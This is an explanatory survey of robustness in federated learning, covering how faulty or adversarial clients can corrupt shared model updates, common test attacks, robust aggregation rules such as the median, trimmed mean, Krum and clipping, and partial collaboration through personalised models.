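# Robustness of federated learning to adversarial or unreliable clients

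## How federated learning works and how clients can damage it

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the clients the current model, collects the changes they compute on their own data, and combines those changes into the next version. The term comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, whose 2016 paper *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* proposed the method for data such as typed text and photographs, which are useful for training but often too private or too large to upload. Google later used it in its Gboard keyboard, and Apple used it in the "Hey Siri" voice classifier. Organisations have also proposed it for drug discovery, health records and reinsurance.

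The data never leave the clients, so the server sees only their updates and cannot check the data behind them. A client with mislabelled records, a faulty program or a hostile owner can send a wrong update. McMahan and colleagues listed corrupted updates among the practical problems of a real system but did not address them. Researchers have since disagreed about the remedy. Some would keep a single shared model and combine the updates by a rule that resists wrong ones. Others would have each client rely less on the rest or share only part of the model, and others think simple limits on each client are enough. For an honest client, the practical question is whether to use the shared model, a model trained alone, or a mixture of the two.

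### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters, written θ. The loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit a set of data. Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters in small steps. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round of federated training into five steps.

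1. The server selects some clients. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected clients download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each client computes an update on its own data, for example by taking several gradient steps.
4. The server collects the updates and averages them. It may stop waiting for slow clients once enough have reported.
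5. The server changes the shared model by the average, and the next round begins.

The original algorithm, federated averaging, weights each client by its number of examples, so a client with 600 counts twice as much as a client with 300. If every client takes a single gradient step on all its data, the weighted average of the gradients equals the gradient of the loss on the pooled data, so the server gets the same step as if it held all the data itself. Clients usually take several steps between rounds, because communication is slow compared with computing on a phone. For simplicity, most of the theory on robustness assumes that each of n clients has the same number of data points, m, and so the same weight.

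### Consumer devices and institutions

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. Cross-device learning runs on very many consumer devices, and cross-silo learning joins a few organisations.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other connected devices | Hospitals, banks, companies, data centres |
| Number | Up to 10 billion | Typically 2 to 100 |
| Availability | A fraction at any one time | Almost always |
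| Participation | Often one round per training task | Most or all rounds |
| Dropouts | 5% or more of the clients in a round | Few |
| Identity | The server cannot address a particular client | The server knows each client |

A typical cross-device task uses 50 to 5,000 devices in each round, runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds and takes between one and ten days. An attacker with a single phone may therefore get only one chance to interfere. If five hospitals train a model together, an attacker inside one of them supplies a fifth of the updates in every round and can adjust them as training goes on. Unlike the owners of a million phones, though, the hospitals know one another and can sign contracts.

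### Why one bad update is enough

Suppose that ten clients train a model with a single parameter. Nine are honest and send updates of about 1 each, which add up to 9. The tenth wants the average to be −5, so it sends −59, and the server computes (9 − 59)/10 = −5. With 999 honest clients whose updates add up to 999, the same client could still make the average −5, but it would have to send −5,999.

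*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved this for any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds the results. One client can make the total equal any vector it likes by sending an update that cancels the others and adds its target. It must know the other updates to hit the target exactly, but a rough guess works nearly as well. If the nine honest updates above added up to 10, the result would be −4.9. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for ordinary gradient descent, where a single faulty machine can completely skew the average. A client can ruin the round just as thoroughly by accident, for example if its program returns a gradient a million times too large.

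The server could give the bad client a weight of zero, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that it would first have to identify that client. This result also qualifies a remark by Avent and colleagues that an adversary with one client may be insignificant among many devices and enormously powerful among a few organisations. The remark holds if something limits the size of an update. Under a plain average, one phone among thousands can do as much damage as one hospital among five, at least in the round for which the server selects it.

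### Kinds of failure

The mildest failure is a client that drops out. The server averages the updates it receives, and little is lost if the missing clients resemble the rest, but they may not. McMahan and colleagues note that speakers of American and British English probably charge their phones at different hours. Because phones usually train while charging, a round can easily miss one group.

Hardware and software faults are worse than a client sending nothing, because a bug in the code that prepares the data, a stalled process or a damaged message can produce an update of any size and direction, even if nobody intended harm. Wrong labels can cause errors even when the client's program works correctly. If a clinic records some diagnoses under the wrong code, for example, its program computes the gradient correctly from the data it has, but the mislabeled records make that gradient slightly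 wrong for the intended task.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a client's training data, by changing labels or altering the examples themselves, and the client trains on it as usual. The attacker does not need to control the client's software, only to influence the data it collects. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client and chooses its update directly, with or without any training. A model poisoner can send any update that data poisoning could produce, so model poisoning is at least as strong. Avent and colleagues conjectured that it is strictly stronger, but in 2019 they knew of no formal result. However, they noted that many more consumer devices may be open to data poisoning than to outright control.

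An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning either the data or the update. The model then works normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. In a standard example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model classifies most pictures correctly but labels a green car as a bird whenever the mark is present. Some backdoors need no mark and make the model misclassify every green car. Backdoors barely change overall accuracy, so checking accuracy doesn't reveal them. Avent and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers planted a backdoor by compromising 10% of the participating devices, even though the server screened for anomalies.

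One person can also create many fake clients, which is called a Sybil attack. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which two such clients were enough to make a model misclassify 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s.

### What "Byzantine" means

The term "Byzantine" comes from the Byzantine Generals Problem, a distributed computing puzzle in which generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some may be traitors. A Byzantine client, or adversarial client, may send anything to the server. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that such clients know the server's rule for combining updates, see every honest update and cooperate with one another. The defender trusts the server and assumes that at most f of the n clients are adversarial, but doesn't know which ones.

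Few real attackers have such powers. Researchers study the worst case mainly because a guarantee against arbitrary updates covers every cause, including bugs that nobody foresaw. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) groups software and hardware bugs, poisoned data and malicious players together. It is fairly realistic to assume that attackers know the model, since the server sends it to every client it selects.

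A defence that must withstand anything a client might send may discard useful information from honest clients, and Avent and colleagues suggest that a rule designed only for poisoned data might do better. Byzantine defences also often miss backdoors, because most of their guarantees concern the overall loss, which a backdoor barely changes.

### The attacks used in tests

Researchers cannot test a defence against every possible update, so they use a few named attacks. Each works by breaking an assumption that some defence relies on.

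Sign flipping is the simplest attack. The adversarial client reverses the direction of its update, which pushes the model towards a higher loss. This exploits the assumption that every update points roughly towards a lower loss. How much harm the attack does depends on the test. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulation in which each client estimates the average of its own numbers. The clients' true averages were centred on 10 to make the attack effective. If they had been scattered evenly around zero, a reversed value would have looked like any other and done little harm.

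Label flipping is a form of data poisoning in which somebody changes the labels on a client's training examples, either at random or systematically, such as by relabeling stop signs as speed limit signs. This violates the assumption that a client's data describe the task correctly. The client still follows the training procedure, so its update tends to have an ordinary size.

A Little Is Enough (ALIE) is a subtler attack that exploits the normal variation among honest updates. If honest updates range from 0.5 to 1.5 for some parameter, a value of 0.6 does not stand out. ALIE makes small shifts of this kind in many parameters at once, and together they can spoil the model or plant a backdoor. Many defences can miss these shifts because they look for outliers, on the assumption that harmful updates lie far from honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (2019), which introduced the attack, claimed that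 it evaded all defences that existed at the time.

Fall of Empires describes an attack that exploits the assumption that a combined update close to the honest average must be a good one. The adversarial clients send an update that points against the honest average but is small enough to stay near it. Suppose the honest updates average 0.2 and typically differ from that by 1. A combined update of −0.1 is only 0.3 from the average, well within the normal spread, but it moves the model in the wrong direction. The attack is easy late in training, when the honest average is small but the honest updates still differ from one another.

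In the Mimic attack, the adversarial clients all send copies of one honest client's updates. An outlier test finds nothing because every update matches a genuine one. With seven honest clients and three adversarial ones, the copied client's data account for four of the ten updates, when they should account for one of seven. The attack exploits the assumption that honest clients all hold similar data, since the extra weight would hardly matter if they did.

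A defence that stops all five attacks may still fail against another, so passing these tests is weaker evidence of robustness than a proof.

### How far honest clients differ

Honest clients in federated learning normally hold different data, which is called data heterogeneity. For example, each phone holds what one person types. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish between differences in labels (hospitals that treat different diseases), in inputs (photographs from cities and from the countryside) and in the amount of data.

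Such differences make attacks harder to detect. Allouah and colleagues explain in *Robust Distributed Learning* that when all honest clients draw their data from one source, an adversary can exploit only the random noise from computing gradients on samples, which known techniques can reduce. When the sources differ, honest updates differ even without this noise. The server then has trouble telling an unusual hospital from a hostile one, and if it discards the unusual hospital's update, it loses information that no other client has.

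In controlled experiments, researchers simulate clients with different data by dividing an ordinary dataset unevenly. They usually use the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to one. With pictures of the ten digits, they draw ten shares for each client, one per digit, and fill its dataset in those proportions. A large value of the parameter α gives every client about the same mix of digits, while a small value may give one client almost nothing but 3s and another mostly 1s and 7s. In *Fine-Tuning Personalization*, Allouah and colleagues treat clients as practically identical at α = 100 and use values such as 3 and 10 for clients that differ. They also test each client on the same mix of classes it trained on. The method is convenient, but it varies only how often each class occurs, not how examples of a class look, which may also differ in practice when,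 for example, two hospitals use different scanners.

Proofs need a measure that does not depend on how somebody dealt out the data. The usual one is gradient dissimilarity, written G. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss of honest client i on its own data and L̄(θ) the average of these losses over the n − f honest clients, with ∇ standing for the gradient. Then G is a number such that, for every θ,

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L̄(θ)‖² ≤ G²,

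where the sum runs over the honest clients. In words, G² is an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean. If three honest clients have gradients 1, 2 and 6 at some θ, the mean is 3, the squared distances are 4, 1 and 9, and their average is about 4.7, so G must be at least 2.2. Clients with identical data have G = 0.

Requiring the bound to hold for every θ is a strong condition. Allouah and colleagues give a regression example in which one client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0. The average squared distance is then θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ grows, so no finite G exists. They use a looser condition for such cases. A smaller α normally means a larger G, but there is no fixed conversion between the two because G depends on the model as well as on the data.

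### Two goals

Papers on robustness pursue two goals, and some of the disagreement comes from comparing results across them. The first goal is a single model with a low average loss L̄(θ) over the honest clients. Adversarial clients are left out of this average because nobody can learn their true data and nobody owes them a good model. The second goal is for each client to have a model with a low loss on its own data, and above all on new cases from the same source. This second goal is the one that matters to a hospital whose patients are unlike those elsewhere, because a model with an excellent average loss can still perform badly on that hospital's patients.

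A personalised model is trained to have low loss for one client while still using information from the others. A client can train the shared model further on its own data, train only with similar clients, or train without sharing some of its parameters. It can also minimise a weighted mixture of its own loss and the average loss over honest clients, where the weight on the average is called the collaboration level.

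A hospital estimating the average recovery time of its own patients illustrates the simplest case that Allouah and colleagues analyse in *Fine-Tuning Personalization*. Suppose the true average is 12 days, while the average across a large group of honest hospitals is 10. If the hospital adopts the group's figure, its squared error is 4. If it uses only its own records, its expected squared error is the variance between patients divided by the number of records. With a variance of 100, that error is 5 for 20 records and 1 for 100 records, so the hospital does better with the group's figure in the first case and with its own records in the second. If adversarial clients pull the group's figure down to 9.5, the squared error from adopting it rises to 6.25, and even the hospital with 20 records should no longer adopt it as it stands.

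## The view that one shared model can be kept by aggregating robustly

Robust aggregation is a response to bad updates that changes only the server. Clients train as before and all receive the same model, but instead of averaging their updates, the server combines them using a rule whose result a minority of arbitrary updates can shift only by a limited amount. Proponents argue that most clients have too little data to train a good model alone, and that a well-chosen rule preserves most of the benefit of training together even when some clients are hostile.

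### How much a group can gain

The gain is clearest when every client's data come from the same source. As in the recovery-time example, a client that estimates an average alone from m data points has an expected squared error of σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of its data. Allouah and colleagues note in *Fine-Tuning Personalization* that if n clients work together and up to f of them are adversarial, the error can fall to the order of ((f + 1)/n) · σ²/m. No method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

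The hospital with 20 records had an error of 5 working alone. In a group of 100 such hospitals, all honest, the error would be 0.05. If four of the 100 are adversarial, it rises to about 0.25, ignoring constant factors. That is five times the error in the honest group, but still only a twentieth of the hospital's error alone. Joining a small group helps much less. With four adversarial hospitals out of ten, the same formula gives an error of 2.5, half that of working alone.

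These figures assume that the server uses a good aggregation rule and that honest hospitals have the same true average. Aggregation rules differ mainly in how well they work when those averages are not the same.

### The main rules

Suppose seven clients each send a single number. Five are honest and send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The other two are adversarial and each send −50, which pulls the plain mean of all seven down to about −13.6.

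The coordinate-wise median sorts the values of each parameter separately and takes the middle one, here 0.9. Replacing −50 with −5,000 would not change it. The trimmed mean, also computed separately for each parameter, drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. With f = 2, it drops both −50s, but also 1.1 and 1.2, leaving 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which also average 0.9. Both rules lose a little accuracy because they discard values from both ends, regardless of which end the attack came from.

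Aggregating each parameter separately can go wrong when clients differ. For example, three honest hospitals might each have a disease that the others never see, and send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns about none of the diseases. The geometric median avoids this by treating each update as a point and finding the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. For the three hospitals, that is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as their mean. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median, so it gives 0.9 in the example with seven clients.

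Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, outputs one of the updates it receives. In the version that *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f nearest updates (counting itself) and keeps the update with the smallest total. In the example, the total is 0.10 for 1.0, 0.15 for both 0.9 and 1.1, and more than 7,700 for −50, so Krum returns 1.0, which happens to be the exact honest average. In general, though, the output has all the noise and peculiarity of a single client's data.

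Clipping keeps every update but limits how far each can pull. In centred clipping the server starts from a reference point v, such as the result of the previous round, and shortens any update that lies farther than a radius τ from it:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the honest values cancel out and each −50 lowers the sum by only 0.5, so the result is 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. If the server keeps repeating the calculation from each new result, it settles at 0.8. Norm bounding, the simplest version, measures each update's length from zero.

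### A common measure of robustness

One example cannot rank these rules, because an attacker would choose different values for each. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues therefore define a measure that covers every possible attack. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²,

where x̄_S is the average of the updates in S and the sum runs over S. The number κ is the robustness coefficient. The condition must hold for every set of n − f updates because the server does not know which set is the honest one. In words, the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average is at most κ times the spread of the honest updates. If all honest clients send the same update, the spread is zero and the rule has to return exactly that update.

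In the example with seven clients, the honest values have an average squared distance of 0.02 from their mean. The median is 0.1 from that mean, a squared distance of 0.01, so its κ must be at least 0.5. It could be larger, since κ has to cover the worst case.

No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that ten clients send eight 0s and two 1s, with f = 2. If the two 1s come from attackers, the honest clients agree exactly, so the rule must return 0. If two of the 0s come from attackers instead, the rule still returns 0, but the honest average is 0.25. The squared error is then 0.0625 and the spread is 0.1875, so κ must be at least their ratio, ⅓, which equals 2/(10 − 4). The formula also requires adversarial clients to be a minority.

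Allouah and colleagues proved values of κ for four of the rules. The value for centred clipping comes from *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), where δ denotes the fraction f/n. The last three columns apply the formulas to 100 clients.

| Rule | Proven κ | f = 1 | f = 5 | f = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
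| Trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.06 | 0.35 | 2.7 |
| Centred clipping | 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ))) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 4.0 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.1 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The value for clipping holds only if the server sets the radius using the honest clients' average and spread, which it doesn't know. The other rules need only an upper limit on f, and the medians don't need even that.

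For the trimmed mean, κ shrinks towards zero as the adversarial share does. For Krum and the medians, it stays above a fixed level even with only one attacker, which is a real weakness of these rules. Suppose ten honest clients send −1 and ten send +1, so their average is 0. If a single adversarial client sends +1, eleven of the 21 values are +1, and the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. The trimmed mean drops one value from each end and returns 1/19, or about 0.05.

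The difference decides whether the promised gain from collaboration survives. In *Fine-Tuning Personalization*, Allouah and colleagues bound the error of a client that adopts the group's estimate. When all honest clients share one distribution, their bound simplifies to

3 · (σ²/m) · [1/(n − f) + κ · (1 − 1/(n − f))].

The first term in the brackets is the ordinary error of averaging n − f honest estimates, and the second is the error that attackers can add. If κ is of order f/n, their sum is of order (f + 1)/n, the rate given earlier. If κ is 4, the bound exceeds σ²/m, so it no longer guarantees that the client does better in the group than alone. A median of similar honest values usually does much better than this upper bound.

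### Mixing each update with its neighbours

Allouah and colleagues brought the weaker rules to order f/n by adding a step they call nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM). Before aggregating, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including the update itself.

In the example with 21 clients, the 20 updates nearest to each +1, counting itself, are eleven +1s and nine −1s, which average 0.1. The 20 nearest to each −1 are ten of each kind, which average 0. Mixing therefore lowers the median from 1 to 0.1. With the seven clients of the first example, every honest value mixes only with the other honest values and becomes exactly 1.0. Each −50 becomes about −19.5 because its average includes three honest values. The median and the trimmed mean are then both 1.0.

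The method works because an adversarial update can enter an honest client's average only by being at least as close as the honest update it displaces, and at most f can do so. Mixing therefore pulls the honest updates together without moving them far from their true average. If a rule has coefficient κ, then the same rule after NNM has a coefficient of at most

κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

For any rule whose κ stays bounded, this is of order f/n, the best order possible.

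However, the constant 8 is large. Wang and colleagues point out that NNM improves the bound only when f/n is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is always less than one ninth. For the median, NNM lowers the bound from 4.5 to 2.3 when 5 of 100 clients are adversarial, but raises it from 7.1 to 16.2 when 20 are. The trimmed mean already has a κ of the right order, and NNM raises its bound from 0.35 to 0.57 even with 5 adversarial clients out of 100. A worse bound does not necessarily mean a worse result, and in the experiments described below NNM greatly improves results well outside the range where it improves the bound.

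NNM also requires the server to compare every pair of updates, so the computation grows with the square of the number of clients, as it does for Krum. This is trivial for 20 hospitals, but a round with 5,000 phones requires more than 12 million comparisons of entire updates.

### From one round to a trained model

The coefficient κ describes a single round, but training repeats the round many times, and the errors might add up or fade. The simplest case to analyse is robust gradient descent. In each step, the server sends out the model θ, the honest clients return their exact gradients, and the server uses the rule F to combine what it receives into one vector R. It then updates the model to θ − γR, where γ is the step size.

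By the definition of gradient dissimilarity, the honest gradients have an average squared distance of at most G² from their mean. An (f, κ)-robust rule therefore outputs a vector R whose squared distance from that mean is at most κG². Far from a good model, the honest average gradient is large, so an error of this size hardly changes its direction and the loss goes down. The gradient shrinks as training proceeds, and once its squared length is about κG², the attackers may be able to cancel it completely, so progress is no longer certain.

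Allouah and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let s be the smoothness constant, which limits how quickly gradients change as θ moves, and let γ = 1/s. After T steps the server returns the model θ̂ for which R was shortest, and

‖∇L̄(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4s · (L̄(θ₀) − L*)/T,

where L̄ is the average loss over honest clients, θ₀ is the starting model and L* is the lowest value that L̄ can approach. Ten times as many steps cut the second term to a tenth and leave the first unchanged. Only a better rule, fewer attackers or more similar clients can reduce it.

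The seven clients from before show that this error comes from differences among the honest clients. Suppose each honest client has the loss ½(θ − aᵢ)², which is lowest when the parameter θ equals that client's number aᵢ, so its gradient is θ − aᵢ. The two adversarial clients send gradients as if their number were −50. The median of the seven gradients is then θ − 0.9 for every θ. Training therefore converges to 0.9, although the average honest loss is lowest at 1.0, and further rounds only bring the model closer to 0.9. If all five honest clients had the number 1.0, training would converge to exactly 1.0.

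Allouah and colleagues prove in *Robust Distributed Learning* that no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n) · G² when clients' data differ. Rules with κ of order f/n reach this bound up to constant factors, and are optimal in that sense. For a neural network, however, a small gradient means only that the average loss is nearly flat around the trained model, which may still be a poor one. The guarantee for these rules also does not cover how the loss varies from one honest client to another.

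### Why momentum helps

Clients usually estimate their gradients from a small random batch of examples, so two clients with identical data still send different updates. This noise widens the spread of honest updates, which lets attacks such as ALIE send more harmful updates that still fall within it.

Momentum reduces the noise before the server sees it. Each honest client keeps a running average u of its gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient g:

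new u = β · u + (1 − β) · g.

With β = 0.9, the latest gradient has a weight of 0.1, the one before it 0.09, then 0.081, and so on. If the noise is independent from step to step, the variance of this average is (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single gradient, which is about a 19th for β = 0.9 and a 200th for β = 0.99. The server then applies its robust rule to updates that are much closer together, so a given κ allows a smaller error. The lower noise also makes it harder for an attacker to hide a small push in the same direction every round. The drawback is that the average includes gradients from slightly outdated models.

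Averaging over time does not remove lasting differences between clients. If a hospital's gradient always lies to one side of the group's because its patients are older, its running average lies there too. Allouah and colleagues show that when clients use momentum with a suitable β and step size, the expected squared gradient is at most 36κG² plus terms that vanish as training continues. The terms that depend on noise shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, but the 36κG² term, which comes from differences in the clients' data, remains. This guarantee holds only on average over the random batches and the server's random choice of which step's model to return, while the one for exact gradients holds in every run.

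### How the rules perform under attack

Allouah and colleagues tested the rules with momentum on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used 17 clients, four of them adversarial, and divided the data very unevenly, with a Dirichlet parameter of α = 0.1. The adversarial clients carried out the five attacks described earlier, one at a time. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. The table gives each method's accuracy, in per cent, under the attack that lowered it most.

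| Rule | Alone | With Bucketing | With NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Bucketing, an earlier method, also mixes updates before aggregation. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups and passes each group's average to the aggregation rule. One adversarial update can corrupt its group's average, so with groups of two, if a quarter of the clients are adversarial, they can corrupt half of the averages.

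Under its worst attack, Krum without NNM did no better than guessing among ten digits (about 10%). NNM raised the worst result of every rule. It lowered the geometric median's accuracy against ALIE from 92.0% to 81.3%, but without NNM the geometric median fell to 57.9% under sign flipping. The worst case is the more useful figure because a server cannot choose which attack it will face.

These results do not match the bounds closely. With four adversarial clients out of 17, adding NNM raises the bound for the median from 8.3 to 23.0, yet accuracy rises from 19.5% to 75.2%. The trimmed mean has a κ of the best order even without NNM, but its accuracy still fell to 27.5%. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain the gap. For now, κ shows how harm grows with the number of attackers, but it is a poor guide to which of two rules will work better in practice.

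Even with the best combination, the attackers reduced the shared model's accuracy by 19 percentage points when clients' data differed this much. The reported figures slightly overstate what a real server would achieve, because each is the highest test accuracy reached at any of the 800 training steps, and a real server could not reliably identify that step. The experiment also leaves out clients that train alone, so it shows that some rules protect a shared model better than others, but not that an honest client should use the resulting model.

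### Two rules from 2026

Recent work has tried to reduce this loss with rules designed for clients that differ. Wang and colleagues start from a weakness of clipping, which is that a clipped update still contributes a deviation of size τ, however extreme the original was. In the earlier example, the server started at the correct value of 1.0, but two values of −50 still moved the result to 0.8. They prove that this bias grows with both the share of attackers and the differences between honest clients, and they argue that it builds up over the rounds.

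In their truncated-quadratic rule, an update farther than τ from the current estimate has no pull at all:

new v = v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v), summing only over updates within τ of v.

The name refers to the penalty that the rule minimises, which grows with the square of the distance up to τ and is flat beyond it. In the example, with τ = 0.5 and the median of 0.9 as the starting point, the first step gives 0.97, and repeating it brings the result to 1.0. The right τ depends on the average and spread of the honest clients' values, so the server estimates these from medians. On MNIST, the estimated τ worked about as well as the true one.

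The new rule has the same proven κ as clipping, so the argument for using it is based on experiments. Wang and colleagues used 20 clients for MNIST and 25 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They distributed a fraction ρ of the data to clients in label order and the rest at random, so the clients' data differ more when ρ is higher. The table shows the lowest accuracy, in per cent, across six attacks.

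| Test | Truncated-quadratic | Coordinate-wise median | Trimmed mean | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ρ = 0.5, f = 5 | 95.0 | 88.1 | 87.9 | 9.8 |
| MNIST, ρ = 0.5, f = 7 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 31.7 | 9.8 |
| MNIST, ρ = 0.7, f = 6 | 92.1 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.4, f = 4 | 68.2 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.2 |

The margins are wide, partly because of the choice of attacks. Wang and colleagues enlarged Fall of Empires to make its updates longer than honest ones, which suits a rule that discards distant updates. Against the subtler ALIE, clipping did better than the truncated-quadratic rule, with 94.3% against 91.5% on MNIST with seven attackers. The six-attack tables also leave out NNM, but in separate tests on MNIST under the enlarged attack, the truncated-quadratic rule beat the older rules even when they were combined with NNM. It also has the practical advantage that the server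 need not know f. When Wang and colleagues configured the rule for almost half the clients being adversarial, its accuracy barely changed, while Krum and the trimmed mean sometimes did badly.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the server can identify at least two clients that are certainly honest. The server first reduces each gradient to its position along the two directions in which the gradients vary most. It then groups points that lie close together, using the distances between the known honest clients to decide what counts as close, and keeps the group that contains those clients or lies nearest to them. Honest clients with unusual data may be left outside this group. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the group's edge, and the server repeats the grouping. The artificial points can link isolated honest gradients to the group.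 The server then drops the artificial points and averages the real gradients in the group.

Because the server has information about which clients to trust, the method can work even when most clients are adversarial. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, where up to 60% were malicious and used the ALIE attack, EnCAgg reached 80.7% accuracy, while the median and the trimmed mean both fell below 17%. With no attackers, plain averaging reached 82.0%. Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method, in which malicious gradients look normal in the two directions that the server examines but are harmful in the others. Against this attack, EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%.

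The rule that adversarial clients must be a minority applies to servers that cannot tell any client apart from the rest, so the 60% figure does not contradict it. A group of hospitals might well have two members that everyone trusts, though a trusted hospital could still have a bug or mislabelled records. A server that trains on anonymous phones has no clients it can trust in this way. It is also unclear how well the method protects unusual clients, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how unevenly they divided the image data. EnCAgg relies on honest gradients differing less from one another than from malicious ones, which becomes less likely as clients' data diverge.

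## The view that each client should collaborate less as differences and attacks grow

A client that distrusts the shared model can still use part of what the group has learned. The hospital with 20 records had an expected squared error of 5 on its own, and adopting the group's figure, which attackers had pulled down to 9.5 days, would raise this to 6.25. If the hospital instead gives its own estimate a weight of 0.56 and the group's figure a weight of 0.44, its expected squared error is 0.56² · 5 + 0.44² · 6.25, or about 2.8. The mixture has a lower expected error than either figure alone because squaring the weights reduces each squared error to less than a third of its size, and the hospital's random error is as likely to offset the group's error as to add to it.

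In *Fine-Tuning Personalization*, Allouah and colleagues generalize this idea. They keep robust aggregation but argue that a client should rely less on its result as the number of adversarial clients grows and honest clients differ more from one another. They conclude that full collaboration is not optimal in most realistic settings with adversarial clients, and that a client with a simple enough task often does better alone.

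### How much weight to give the group

The best weight has a simple formula when nobody is attacking. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, studied a client that mixes its own estimate of an average with somebody else's. If the client's own expected squared error is e₀ and the other estimate's is e₁, the best weight on the other estimate is

e₀/(e₀ + e₁).

The mixture's error is then lower than e₀ by a fraction equal to the weight. For the hospital, the weight is 5/(5 + 6.25), or 0.44, so the error falls by 44%. If the hospital had 100 records, its own error would be 1, the best weight would be 0.14, and mixing would reduce the error by only 14%.

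This formula gives a weight of zero only if the client's own estimate is already perfect, so in all other cases a little collaboration helps, even with a group whose data are very different. But Grimberg and colleagues show that a client using more than twice the best weight does worse than it would alone. They give the example of a client whose true average lies half a standard deviation from that of a very large group. The best weight is about 0.29 with 10 data points and 0.04 with 100. With 100 data points, a client that weighted the two estimates equally would have 6.5 times the error of its own estimate.

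The formula assumes that the two estimates' errors are independent. An attacker who sees a client's update could try to push the group's estimate in the same direction as the client's own error, and mixing would then cancel less of that error. The formula also doesn't show how e₁ depends on the number of attackers, which Allouah and colleagues set out to calculate.

### The objective and the algorithm

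For a model with many parameters, a client can mix losses instead of estimates. Client i looks for the parameters θ that minimise

(1 − λ) · Lᵢ(θ) + λ · L̄(θ),

where Lᵢ is its loss on its own data, L̄ is the average loss over the honest clients, and λ is the collaboration level. At λ = 0 the client trains alone, and at λ = 1 every honest client has the same objective. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, had already analysed this kind of mixture, which they called data interpolation, but they did not consider adversarial clients.

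A client cannot compute L̄ directly because it does not know which other clients are honest. Allouah and colleagues therefore have each client estimate the gradient of L̄ with a robust rule. In every round, client i does the following.

1. It sends its current model θᵢ to all the other clients.
2. It receives a gradient from each of them. An honest client j returns the gradient of its own loss at θᵢ, while an adversarial client may return anything.
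3. It computes the gradient gᵢ of its own loss at θᵢ.
4. It combines all n gradients, including its own, into one vector R with a robust aggregation rule.
5. It changes its model to θᵢ − η · ((1 − λ) · gᵢ + λ · R), where η is the step size. If the result lies outside the permitted range of parameters, it takes the nearest point inside.

For example, suppose a client's own gradient is 2, the honest average is 1, and attackers pull the robust result R down to 0.6. At λ = 1, the client follows a gradient of 0.6 instead of 1, an error of 0.4. At λ = 0.5, it follows 1.3 instead of 1.5, which halves the error to 0.2.

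This algorithm needs many gradients because each client acts as the server for its own model. With 20 clients, a round requires 400 gradients instead of 20, and with 600 clients it requires 360,000. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that its communication is inefficient, and they use it mainly to study what partial collaboration can achieve.

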